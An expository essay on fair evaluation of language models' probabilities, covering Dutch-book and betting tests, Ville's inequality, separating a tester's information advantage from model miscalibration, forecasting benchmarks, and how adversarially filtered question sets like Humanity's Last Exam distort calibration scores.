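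Even if the bookie knows no more than you do, the loss may not show that 0.5 is the wrong credence. In *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, Bradley and Leitgeb give the example of a coin flip followed by an offer of an even bet on heads. If the coin landed tails, the bet uses real money, but if it landed heads, somebody has secretly swapped all the notes for perfect forgeries. You should refuse the bet, because you can lose real money but win only fake money, but your credence in heads should stay at 0.5, since the offer looks the same either way.

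Beauty faces much the same problem, because the second ticket on heads is on offer only when it is certain to lose. If the model buys at a price *p* in every session, its average gain per flip is

½(1 − *p*) − ½(2*p*) = ½ − 1.5*p*,

which is zero when *p* is 1/3. This calculation uses only the coin's ordinary chance of 1/2 and the number of tickets. It therefore gives the right price for a bettor who will buy every time, whatever they should believe on waking.

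*Bayesian Beauty* points out that if Beauty's betting odds needn't match her credences, as the reply claims, this casts doubt on the general practice of reading credences from betting odds, on which every Dutch book argument relies. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, also find Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism unconvincing. They have other worries about Hitchcock's argument, but construct a new set of bets in favour of 1/3 that they think avoids these problems.

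*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a 2008 blog post, accepts that Beauty should bet according to a credence of 1/2, but denies that losing makes her irrational. In its example, a ticket costs $40 and pays $100 on heads. If the coin landed tails, Beauty can't control today what she does on the other day. Buying a ticket today therefore gains her $60 or loses her $40 with equal probability, so she should buy. But she will reason the same way on both days, so after tails she buys both times and loses $80, which makes her average loss $10 per flip. The post compares this to a game between two clones, where each does what is best given the other's choice and both end up worse off.

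An evaluator doesn't have to settle this dispute to run a fair test. If only one session per flip counts, chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on the coin, the break-even price is 1/2. If every session counts, it is 1/3. Which sessions count also affects accuracy scores. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) notes that someone who always says "heads" is right in half of the experiments but only a third of the awakenings. The safest design makes the number of sessions independent of the event in question.

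This can go wrong by accident. A testing program might restart a task in a fresh session whenever the server is faulty, and prompt the model each time for the probability of a fault. If the server is faulty on half of all days, and each faulty day produces two sessions while every other day produces one, then two thirds of the sessions fall on faulty days. A model that always answers 0.5 would look badly calibrated if the evaluator counted sessions, but perfectly calibrated if the evaluator counted days.

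### Copying the model

Copies can show how a model updates, as in Lewis's bets, but they can also reveal random variation that the model cannot predict. Suppose that on learning that the drug has passed its trial, a model moves at random to 0.7 or 0.9, with an average of 0.8, the correct value. An evaluator who copies the random seed (the number that determines the software's random choices) knows which value the model will move to. If it is 0.7, the evaluator sells the model the conditional ticket at 0.8 and later buys it back at 0.7. If it is 0.9, the evaluator buys the ticket at 0.8 and later sells it back at 0.9. Either way, the evaluator gains 0.10 if the drug passes, and a side bet on the trial can turn this into a certain gain of 0.05. The evaluator can prevent this by planning the bets using one set of runs and trading against another set with new seeds.

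An evaluator can also use a copy to find out what the model will choose. The evaluator might ask the model for the probability that it will say "blue" when asked to name a colour. If a copy has just said "blue", the evaluator can buy the ticket at any price below 1. The model has no copy to consult, so its loss doesn't show that it reasoned badly. This bet is much like the one against Charlotte's credence about her own credence, except that it concerns a future choice.

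*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer in which a buyer who knows all the rules can still expect to lose money by being predictable. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she thought the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so whichever box the buyer takes has only a 0.25 probability of containing the $3. The buyer's expected return from taking a box is therefore 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

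Causal decision theory recommends buying a box, although the obvious response is to buy nothing. On this theory, you should judge an option only by what it would cause, and today's choice cannot change what the seller did yesterday. She left at most one box empty, so the probabilities of money in the two boxes add up to at least 1. At least one box therefore has a probability of 0.5 or more, which makes it worth at least $1.50. On the rival theory, evidential decision theory, you should judge an option by what you would expect if you chose it, so you should buy nothing.

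Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A buyer who follows causal decision theory knows on Monday that they will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25. So they pay the $0.20, although they could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

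This seems to break Hitchcock's rule, because the seller knows something about the buyer's choice that the buyer doesn't. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a separate predictor could fill the boxes and hand them to a seller who never looks inside. This satisfies the rule for the bookie but not the equal-information condition, because the prediction still determines what the boxes contain. A better defence is that the buyer could avoid the loss without knowing the prediction, by declining the offer. The offer therefore reveals a weakness in how the buyer makes decisions, even though the buyer's probabilities can be coherent.

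The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, which makes it harder for defenders of causal decision theory to reply that nobody can predict a buyer who really follows it. If she is right 60% of the time, she still profits by putting any amount between $2 and $2.50 in the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. Language models can be nearly this predictable, as GPT-OSS-120B was when Andrews and Sarkar repeated their questions.

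A buyer could choose a box by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict, and would then find money at least half the time. The seller can respond by emptying both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. When the buyer is a language model, the evaluator usually controls the random seed, so making apparently random choices may not protect the model.

Another defence is that a theory's advice can reasonably change over time. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expects you to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Before she makes her prediction, causal decision theory recommends committing yourself to leave the $1,000, but afterwards it recommends taking both boxes. Its defenders can explain that the advice changes because you can no longer influence what is in the closed box. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that no such event happens between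 Monday and Tuesday in their example, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday.

Some changes to the theory help. A buyer who chose a policy for both days in advance and stuck to it would refuse to pay the $0.20, but would still buy a box when there is only one decision to make. A buyer who considered several probability distributions and judged each option by the worst of them would not buy any boxes. By contrast, according to the blog post on Sleeping Beauty, followers of causal decision theory will lose money in its game with clones but are still choosing rationally.

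Evaluators who want to test a model's probabilities should therefore leave out bets on its own future choices. To learn how the model acts when someone can predict it, they should tell it how accurate the predictor is, let it decline, and report the result as a test of decision-making.

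## Betting on outcomes: separating miscalibration from the evaluator's extra information

Sure-loss tests can't detect when a model's probabilities are coherent but wrong. To detect this, the tester has to bet on outcomes and see who makes a profit over many bets. But a better-informed tester can also win such bets against a sensible model, as with the covered coin. The evaluator therefore needs to know how much of the tester's winnings came from the model's errors and how much from the tester's extra information.

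### Test capital

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe a way of keeping score in such tests. The tester starts with 1 unit of play money, the test capital, and can never owe more than they have. Each round has three steps:

1. The model states a probability, such as 0.5 for rain tomorrow.
2. The tester stakes part of the capital at the price this sets.
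3. The outcome arrives, and the tester takes whatever they now have into the next round.

Suppose the tester thinks the chance of rain is 0.6. They might spend a fifth of their capital on rain tickets at 0.5 each, which multiplies the capital by 1.2 if it rains and by 0.8 if it doesn't. If the model's probability of 0.5 is right, the multiplier averages 1, so the capital doesn't grow on average.

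The tester's capital can still grow by luck, but the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that large gains are unlikely. If the probabilities are right, capital that starts at 1 has a probability of at most 1/20 of ever reaching 20, and at most 1/*α* of ever reaching any target *α*. A tester who turns 1 into 20 therefore has good evidence against the probabilities.

This limit covers the whole test, however long it lasts, so the tester can check the capital after every bet and stop at any point. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this, because someone who keeps checking will eventually find a "significant" result by chance. In a survey cited by Ramdas and colleagues, 56% of over 2,000 psychologists admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

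### Where the proof uses the tester's information

Ville's inequality has a short proof. Suppose the tester stops when the capital reaches 20 or after a fixed number of rounds, whichever comes first. If every bet is fair, the capital at the end averages 1. Because the capital is never negative, the probability that it reaches 20 is at most 1/20, since a higher probability would make the average more than 20 × 1/20 = 1. This limit is the same for any number of rounds, so it also holds for a test with no fixed end.

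The proof holds only if every bet is fair given everything the tester knows when placing it. A price of 0.5 is fair to someone who hasn't seen the covered coin, but a tester who has seen it can double their capital on every flip and is certain to have 32 after five flips. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence that the model's probabilities are wrong given the tester's information, though they may still be right given the model's information.

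Extra information can also affect when the test stops. Suppose the tester bets half the capital on heads at every flip of a fair coin, so that heads multiplies the capital by 1.5 and tails by 0.5. An assistant who sees each flip in advance ends the test just before the first tails. The final capital then averages twice the starting capital, although the tester followed a fixed betting rule and never saw a flip in advance.

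Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, found the same effect in a subtler case. They simulated a bettor who tested whether a series of ones and zeros was random, using only a summary of the data to place bets. The stopping rule used the data itself and ended the test after five zeros in a row. The series was random, so the capital should have averaged at most 1, but over 10,000 runs it averaged 1.39. They also warn against averaging the capital of two testers who have different information, because Ville's limit may no longer hold for the average. An evaluator can restore the limit by first shrinking the less-informed tester's capital with a function called an adjuster, but this loses some evidence.

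Past results count as information too. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) proposes monitoring a model in use by betting on patterns in its past errors. The method turns each outcome into a number between 0 and 1 that is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range if the model is still calibrated. The bettor then stakes more on the parts of the range where past numbers have clustered.

Using past results to choose bets is fair to a model that also sees those results, but a language model that answers in fresh sessions doesn't see them. Suppose the model knows that a coin is bent, but not which way, and gives heads a probability of 0.5 in every session. That is sensible given what it knows, but an evaluator who has watched the coin land heads 70 times out of 100 can profit by betting on heads at those odds. The evaluator can remove this advantage by including the earlier results in the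 prompt.

### Splitting the winnings

Each bet multiplies the capital, so it is easier to track the logarithm of the capital, because gains and losses then add. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and a tester who gains one bit per bet doubles their capital each time. Reaching 20 times the starting capital takes log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits.

If the model gives an event a probability of *p* and the tester knows that the right probability is *q*, the tester's capital grows fastest with a bet that multiplies it by *q*/*p* if the event happens and by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. This can be split into two parts. Let *Y* be the outcome, *F* the model's information and *G* the tester's information, which includes everything in *F*. Let *p*(*Y*) be the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. The best multiplier is then

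P(*Y* | *G*) / *p*(*Y*) = [P(*Y* | *F*) / *p*(*Y*)] × [P(*Y* | *G*) / P(*Y* | *F*)].

Taking logarithms and averaging gives

expected growth = E[D(P(*Y* | *F*) ‖ *p*)] + I(*Y*; *G* | *F*).

The first term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probability that the model's information supports and the one it stated. It measures the model's error and is zero if the model uses its information perfectly. The second term, the conditional mutual information, is the tester's information advantage. It measures how much *G* reduces the uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already has *F*. It doesn't depend on *p*, so the model can't reduce it by answering better.

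Hirono and Hidaka (2015), in *Jarzynski-type equalities in gambling*, derive the same two terms as an upper limit on the growth of a gambler's money when the odds reflect no special information. The second term comes from J. L. Kelly's 1956 analysis of a gambler whose informant is sometimes wrong.

Suppose a tester has an informant of this kind, who says how a fair coin has landed and is right 75% of the time. The model rightly prices heads at 0.5. The tester follows the tip, which multiplies the capital by 1.5 when the informant is right and by 0.5 otherwise. The average growth is

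0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5 ≈ 0.189 bits.

At that rate, the capital reaches 20 after about 23 bets, although any one run may take more or fewer, and the tester then rejects a model that has made no mistake.

Now suppose the model does make a mistake. It still says 0.5, but its own information supports 0.6, and this time the tester has no tip. The average growth is

0.6 × log₂ 1.2 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.029 bits,

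so the tester needs about 149 bets to reach 20. The test takes more than six times as long to reject the model that is wrong as the one that is right.

If the tester has the informant and the model also makes this mistake, the growth is about 0.21 bits per bet, of which only 0.03 bits come from the model's error. An evaluator who reported the tester's whole gain as miscalibration would overstate the error about sevenfold.

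### Testers who misuse or misdate their tips

These figures assume that the tester makes the best possible use of the information. *The Bayesian Origins of Growth Rates in Stochastic Environments* (2022) shows that growth otherwise falls by the average divergence between the right probabilities and the ones the bettor believes. If the informant is right 75% of the time but the tester believes it is 95%, the loss is 0.325 bits per bet. This exceeds the 0.189 bits that the tip could add, so the tester's capital shrinks. A tester's failure to win therefore doesn't show that the model is well calibrated, or even that the tester had no useful information.

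The value of a series of tips also depends on when they arrive. According to *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing* (2009), a gambler who receives tips during the betting gains only from those that arrive before each bet. A gambler who has the whole series at the start may gain more, because later tips can contain evidence about earlier outcomes. Evaluators can accidentally give a tester this advantage when they replay old forecasts from a saved file, so the file should record when each item arrived.

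Hirono and Hidaka also offer a way to detect a bettor who is using inside information. Their method multiplies each bet's multiplier by the price of the outcome that occurred, then divides by that outcome's right probability. Without inside information, the average result is exactly 1, whatever the betting strategy. For the tester who exploits the model's mistake without a tip, the multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 become 1.2 × 0.5/0.6 = 1 and 0.8 × 0.5/0.4 = 1. For the tester with the tip on the fair coin, the average is 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.25.

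The evaluator has to know the right probabilities given the model's information, so this check suits artificial tests such as ProteinWorld, where a program calculates them. The check could detect that a testing program had accidentally gained access to the answers.

### Calibrated relative to what?

The model's price for the coin was right given its own information and wrong given the informant's, so calibration also has to be relative to an information set. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Strähl and Ziegel, 2015) distinguishes several versions. A forecast is *ideal* relative to an information set if it equals the probability of the event given that information. It is *auto-calibrated* if it equals the probability of the event given only the forecast itself, which is ordinary calibration. A forecaster is *cross-calibrated* if their forecasts remain right given other forecasters'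 forecasts as well.

In the barometer example from the first section, the owner rightly says 0.6 on 40 days out of 100 and 0.1 on the rest. The example shows how an evaluator can have extra information without the system being miscalibrated.

| Forecaster | Auto-calibrated? | Ideal given own information? | Cross-calibrated with someone who says 0.6 or 0.1 by the barometer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a barometer, says 0.6 or 0.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
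| Has no barometer, always says 0.3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has a barometer but ignores it, always says 0.3 | Yes | No | No |
| Has a barometer, says 0.9 or 0.1 | No | No | No |

The forecaster without a barometer is not cross-calibrated because it still says 0.3 on days when the other forecaster says 0.6, and it rains on 60% of those days. Cross-calibration is a sensible requirement for a user choosing which forecaster to trust, but as a test of reasoning it would penalise the forecaster for not having a barometer.

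Establishing cross-calibration can also take a very large amount of data. Strähl and Ziegel simulated an earlier test, by Feinberg and Stewart, which sorts each of two forecasters' probabilities into five ranges and checks all 25 combinations. The better-informed forecaster was cross-calibrated, but passed only 11% of the time with 10,000 forecasts and 85% of the time with a million. Strähl and Ziegel propose other tests, including some based on regression.

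A tester who sees only the stated probabilities is testing auto-calibration. This tester has no information advantage, since the model has the same probabilities, but can't catch the forecaster who ignores the barometer. The model's error therefore has two parts of its own:

E[D(P(*Y* | *F*) ‖ *p*)] = E[D(P(*Y* | *p*) ‖ *p*)] + I(*Y*; *F* | *p*).

The first part is miscalibration that anyone can find by comparing the forecasts with the results. The second is information that the model had but left out of its forecast. A tester who has noticed the pattern gains about 0.18 bits a day against the forecaster who says 0.9 on days that are wet 60% of the time. A tester who looks only at forecasts and results gains nothing against the forecaster who ignores the barometer, although using the barometer would yield about 0.21 bits a day.

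### Disclosing the tester's information

An evaluator can also try to remove the information advantage by giving the model everything the tester has:

1. The model states its probabilities, and the tester bets using the extra information.
2. In a new session, the evaluator adds this information to the prompt, says how reliable it is, and asks for the probabilities again. Everything else stays the same.
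3. The tester bets on the same events at the new prices, with the same information as before.

In the second round, the tester and the model have the same information, so the second term of the split is zero. Any remaining gain for the tester comes from how the model handled the enlarged prompt.

Treating the fall in the tester's gains as the information advantage and the remainder as the original error can give badly wrong estimates, even with the coin. The evaluator now tells the model which side the informant named and that the informant is right 75% of the time. The growth figures below are in bits per bet.

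| Model's new price for the side named | Tester's growth before | Tester's growth after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (correct) | 0.189 | 0 | 0.189 |
| 0.625 (moves halfway) | 0.189 | 0.051 | 0.138 |
| 0.95 (overreacts) | 0.189 | 0.325 | −0.136 |

The information advantage was 0.189 in all three rows. The model's first answer, 0.5, was right each time, so the remainder of 0.051 or 0.325 measures only how badly the model used the tip. In general, the fall equals the information advantage plus the model's original error minus its new error, so it equals the information advantage only if the two errors are the same size.

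Disclosure can also correct a model's mistake without adding any information. Suppose the prompt lists 60 past returns, and the evaluator adds a note that 9 of them were below −1, which the model could have counted itself. If the model's forecast improves after the note, the evaluator's gains fall because the model corrected an error, but the fall would look like the loss of an information advantage. The evaluator can check for this by running another version in which the note only restates or organises what was already in the prompt.

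Experiments suggest that language models use disclosed forecasts imperfectly. In an early experiment, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, 2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 2 make forecasts, then showed them the median forecast of a human crowd and asked again. The models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%. Simply averaging the human and machine forecasts would have been more accurate still, so part of the models' remaining error came from how they combined the two.

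In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) found something similar with a newer model. They took 150 questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, saved search results every two days while the questions were open, and later gave models this frozen evidence. Without the market price, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score 0.028 worse than the market's. When given the price, it kept about half of its disagreement with the market, and its score improved by 0.018, leaving it 0.010 worse than the market's.

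Copying the price would have closed the gap entirely. The models' own forecasts didn't seem to add much to it. On each question's last set of evidence, a blend of 80% market price and 20% average model forecast scored 0.179, slightly worse than the price alone, which scored 0.176. But this information wasn't available to Gemini in advance, and a forecaster who doesn't know how accurate a market is might reasonably move only partway toward its price. The set-up also let Gemini trade and showed it the position it held, so the price wasn't the only thing that changed. A cleaner test would add only the price and a record of how accurate such prices have been.

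### When nobody knows what the model knew

For most real questions, an evaluator can't list everything in *F*, because nobody knows exactly what a model retained from its training data. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, recommends looking only at the information in the forecasts themselves. Any forecast that makes ideal use of its information is auto-calibrated, so a forecaster that isn't auto-calibrated has made an error, whatever it knew.

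In ForecastGym, events to which Claude Sonnet 5 gave a probability of around 0.05 happened 38% of the time. In one case, it mistook undated pages about a 2018 win for news about an upcoming match. Part of the discrepancy may come from the choice of questions, since Tao and colleagues dropped those that the market priced below 10% or above 90% and didn't mention this in the prompt. But the other three models in the main comparison did less badly on the same questions.

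If the forecasts are auto-calibrated, the evaluator still can't tell whether the model ignored information or never had it. A tester with a barometer gains 0.21 bits a day from a forecaster who always says 0.3, whether or not that forecaster also has one. But the evaluator can report a range for the model's error, which is at least the gain available to a tester who sees only the model's stated probabilities and at most the gain available to the best-informed tester. For a forecaster who always says 0.3, the range is 0 to 0.21 bits a day.

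Accuracy scores allow a similar split, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy introduced in 1973:

average score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Uncertainty depends only on how variable the events are. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Under the Brier score, the forecaster who always says 0.3 has no miscalibration and no resolution, and scores 0.21. The one who says 0.9 or 0.1 has a miscalibration of 0.036 but a resolution of 0.06, and gets a lower, better score of 0.186.

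*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) compares two methods of forecasting how much a stock-index future would fluctuate each day. The method that used trading data from within each day scored much better (1.775 against 2.522, where lower is better), but it failed a standard calibration test that the other passed easily. Its miscalibration was only 0.034, while its advantage in resolution was 0.781. An evaluator who reported only the calibration test would have preferred the forecasts with the worse score.

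In ForecastGym, the average forecast of the four models was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its resolution. The market's advantage therefore came from information that the models either lacked or failed to use. To find out which, Tao and colleagues looked at the 111 cases where the models trailed the market by more than 0.1 on the Brier score. They gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the outcomes and had it look for a fact that would have improved each forecast, then check whether the models had seen it.

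Public information missing from the models' evidence accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. For one album, every search service returned sales projections of at most 46,000 copies in the first week. The market's probability of more than 50,000 was 0.99, and the album sold 61,000. The models also made clear mistakes. Every model read that the Panama Canal's limits allowed at most 226 crossings in a week, and the question was whether there would be more than 225. Three of them still gave this a probability between 0.43 and 0.60, while the market's was 0.06. The threefold figure is rough, because a judge who knows the outcome may treat a fact as decisive that wouldn't have looked decisive beforehand.

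Giving several models the same frozen evidence also helps to isolate errors. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.244 on each question's last set of evidence, compared with 0.217 to 0.220 for the other three. Different search results can't explain the gap, because all four models had the same ones. Different background knowledge probably explains little of it, because without any evidence all four did worse than always answering 0.5.

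To check a single forecast, the evaluator can ask the model about the relevant fact in a separate session, without mentioning the forecast. If the model can't state the canal's weekly limit, it probably lacked the information. If it can state the limit but gave 226 crossings a probability of 0.5, it had the information and didn't use it well.

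## Calibration scores when the question-setter knows the answers

An evaluator's extra information can distort a calibration test even if nobody places a bet. A question-setter who knows the answers can choose questions that make a well-calibrated model look overconfident.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, assigns 80% confidence to each answer and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. To make the test harder, the setter keeps all 200 questions the model missed but only 200 of those it got right. The model's confidence on these 400 questions is still 80%, but only half its answers are right. It now looks overconfident by 30 percentage points, even though its answers and confidence haven't changed.

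The effect depends on how much more often the setter keeps misses than hits. If the model's confidence is *c*, and the setter keeps a share *h* of the hits and a share *m* of the misses, the share of right answers in the finished test is

*ch* / (*ch* + (1 − *c*)*m*).

In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.25 / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.5. The same setter would change the results of a calibrated model at other levels of confidence as follows:

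| Model's confidence | Right answers in the full set | Right answers in the setter's test |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 27% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% |

A setter who preferred hits would make the same model look underconfident.

Dawid's theorem on calibration does not cover this kind of selection. The setter can select this way without seeing the model's answers, just by knowing which questions mislead most of those who try them.

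### Random and selected questions in tests of people

Psychologists encountered this problem in studies of human overconfidence. In a typical study, people choose which of two answers is right and say how sure they are, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Their average confidence usually exceeds the share of questions they get right. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that much of this gap came from how the questions were chosen. They knew of no study in which researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined population.

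On their theory, people answer such questions by using cues. If one West German city had a soccer team in the top national league and another didn't, the city with the team was larger in 91% of cases. Someone who relies on this cue and is 91% sure is therefore well calibrated over all such pairs of cities. But a setter looking for a good quiz question may prefer the exceptions. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong. (It is Rome.)

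To test the theory, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They then asked 80 students which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The same students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. A second experiment repeated the comparison with 97 new students and 21 newly drawn cities.

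| Experiment and questions | Average confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: general knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 |
| First: random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| Second: general knowledge | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 |
| Second: random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 |

In the first experiment, warning half the students about overconfidence didn't change their confidence. Offering a prize for the best performance didn't reduce it either.

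The psychologist Peter Juslin tested the setter's role more directly in 1994. *Can People Identify “Deceptive” or “Misleading” Items* (Koriat, 2017) recounts that Juslin asked some participants to select questions that would be a good test of other people's knowledge. He did not tell them to look for trick questions. The questions they selected produced strong overconfidence, while questions drawn at random from the same subject produced none.

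Koriat's experiments suggest why knowing the answers matters. He warned 20 students that some pairs of drawings misled most people about which line was longer or which shape was larger, and asked them to find those pairs. They flagged 53% of the misleading pairs and 51% of the others, so the warning barely helped. People who looked for misleading general-knowledge questions also failed, unless Koriat told them the correct answers. A person taking a test therefore can't easily adjust their confidence for individual misleading questions, even when they know the test contains some.

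### Were the random questions just easier?

The students in the first experiment got 72% of the city questions right but only 53% of the general-knowledge questions. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky replied in 1992 that this difference in difficulty could explain the whole result. People generally look more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Griffin and Tversky also found overconfidence on three sets of questions about US states, where people got between 49% and 68% right.

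Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones and found that overconfidence returned, which shows that the subject matter was not the cause. But they chose those 50 by how many people got them wrong, so the comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of selection.

In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) compared results from 95 groups of people who had answered selected questions and 35 groups who had answered randomly drawn ones. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds of question. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point. When they matched the harder sets for accuracy, at an average of 65%, overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the random ones, so difficulty alone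 doesn't explain the difference. They advise caution about causes, because the studies differed in many other ways.

The 5 points that remain on hard random questions may not show a fault either. On a scale from 50% to 100%, someone who gets half the questions right can't appear underconfident. Luck has a similar effect. Someone who is rightly 80% sure of every answer might take two tests of 50 questions and get 36 right on one and 44 on the other. They would then look 8 points overconfident on the "hard" test and 8 points underconfident on the "easy" one.

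Merkle proves in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* that, for this reason, even perfectly calibrated people will almost always show a hard-easy effect across tests. When Juslin and colleagues corrected their own laboratory's random samples for luck and for the ends of the scale, the effect shrank by about two thirds, and the remainder was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A hard-easy effect is therefore poor evidence of bad reasoning, in a person or a model.

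### When miscalibration is evidence of irrationality

The philosopher Kevin Dorst asks when an evaluator may move from "this person's confidence didn't match the results" to "this person was more confident than their evidence justified". Dorst (2020), in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, gives two conditions, which he calls Deference and Independence:

- **Deference:** if the evaluator learned that the person's evidence justified an average confidence of 80% in a group of answers, the evaluator would be 80% confident in each of them too.
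- **Independence:** once the evaluator knows that average, learning that some of the answers were right or wrong doesn't change their confidence in the rest.

When both hold, calibration is informative. In Dorst's example, somebody gives 50 answers with 80% confidence. The evaluator initially considers every whole percentage from 60% to 99% equally likely to be the justified average, so the chance that it is below 75% is 37.5%. If 70% of the answers are right, that chance rises to 78%.

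Independence fails if knowing one answer would tell you the others. Suppose someone will draw a coin at random from an urn of 60 double-headed and 40 double-tailed coins, then toss it 100 times. Before the draw, you should be 60% confident of heads on each toss, but the tosses will be all heads or all tails, so you are certain to look badly miscalibrated. A test of a language model has the same weakness if many of its questions depend on one fact, such as who won an election.

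Deference fails when the evaluator has selected the questions by their answers. Dorst points out that anyone, however rational, will fail a test from which the setter has secretly removed every true claim. The setter with 400 questions made a milder version of this test. If the model's evidence justifies 80% confidence, the setter, knowing how they chose the questions, should expect even a perfect reasoner to get only half of them right. A score of 30% would be evidence of overconfidence, since by the formula above it corresponds to about 63% right in the full set.

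Dorst therefore recommends comparing people's results with those expected from a rational person on the same test, rather than with perfect calibration. He adds that knowing the overall score can make Deference fail even when nobody has tampered with the questions. An unusually low score suggests that the questions were misleading, in which case a rational person would also look overconfident. Such a score suggests overconfidence only if the evaluator has independent reason to think a rational person would have scored higher.

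### A test built from questions that models failed

Some of the best-known tests of language models deliberately choose questions based on how models answer them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, who could win part of a $500,000 prize pool. The organisers tested each question on several leading models before it could be submitted, and rejected it if the models answered correctly. A multiple-choice question could also pass if the models did worse on average than random guessing. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed, and expert reviewers chose the final set from these. OpenAI also collected the short factual questions in SimpleQA (2024) adversarially against GPT-4's answers.

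Phan and colleagues then asked eight models for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Accuracy ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, and calibration error ranged from 73 to 89. Calibration error here is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped by stated confidence. A model that was 90% confident in every answer and got 10% right would score 80.

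Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low accuracy is "partially by design". They interpret the calibration errors as a failure to recognise questions beyond the models' capabilities, but the design also affects those errors. About 81% of attempts did not produce a question that passed the filter. If a single model had done all the filtering, been 81% sure of every answer and got 81% right, it would have been perfectly calibrated across all the questions it was given. But all its answers to the questions that passed would have been wrong, so its calibration error on those questions would have been 81, which is in the middle of the published range.

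The real filtering was more complicated than in the example. It used several models, and contributors could revise a question and try again. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding answer options. They had no matching step for a model that reasoned well but made a mistake at the end. Neither the example nor the published errors can show whether the models were well calibrated on the submitted questions.

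The errors do show that the models' confidence was little help in predicting which of these particular questions they would miss. A calibrated model could have been much less confident on the questions it missed. Suppose it gave 90% confidence on half of 1,000 questions and 10% on the other half, and was right at those rates. It would have missed 50 of the first half and 450 of the second, with an average confidence of 18% on the misses. High confidence on the missed questions therefore suggests that the models could not tell which questions were hard for them. Someone who consults a model only on obscure academic problems has good reason to worry about that.

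The filter distorts later models' scores less, because they don't make exactly the same mistakes. Suppose an old model is 80% sure of each answer and misses 200 of 1,000 questions, and the setter keeps only those 200. The old model gets none of them right, so it looks overconfident by 80 points. A newer model is 90% sure of each answer and misses 100 of the 1,000, including 60 of the 200 that the setter kept. It gets 140 of the 200 right, or 70%, so it looks overconfident by 20 points. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the newer one would get 90% on the filtered test and the distortion would disappear. Models that learn from similar text probably share many mistakes, so some distortion is likely to remain.

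### How filtering collects wrong answer keys

Filtering also raises the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. When a model answers such a question correctly, it is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and the filtering model correctly answers 80% of the other 970. The filter keeps the 194 sound questions that the model missed. It also keeps the 30 faulty ones, unless the model gives the same wrong answer as the key. Wrong keys therefore rise from 3% of the submissions to 13% of the test. If the model had correctly answered 90% of the sound questions, wrong keys would make up 24% of the test, so the share of wrong keys increases as the filtering model improves.

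Because of these errors, even a later model that answered every sound question correctly, with full confidence, would score only 194 out of 224, or 87%, and look overconfident by 13 points. For the strongest models, wrong answer keys can account for most of the apparent miscalibration.

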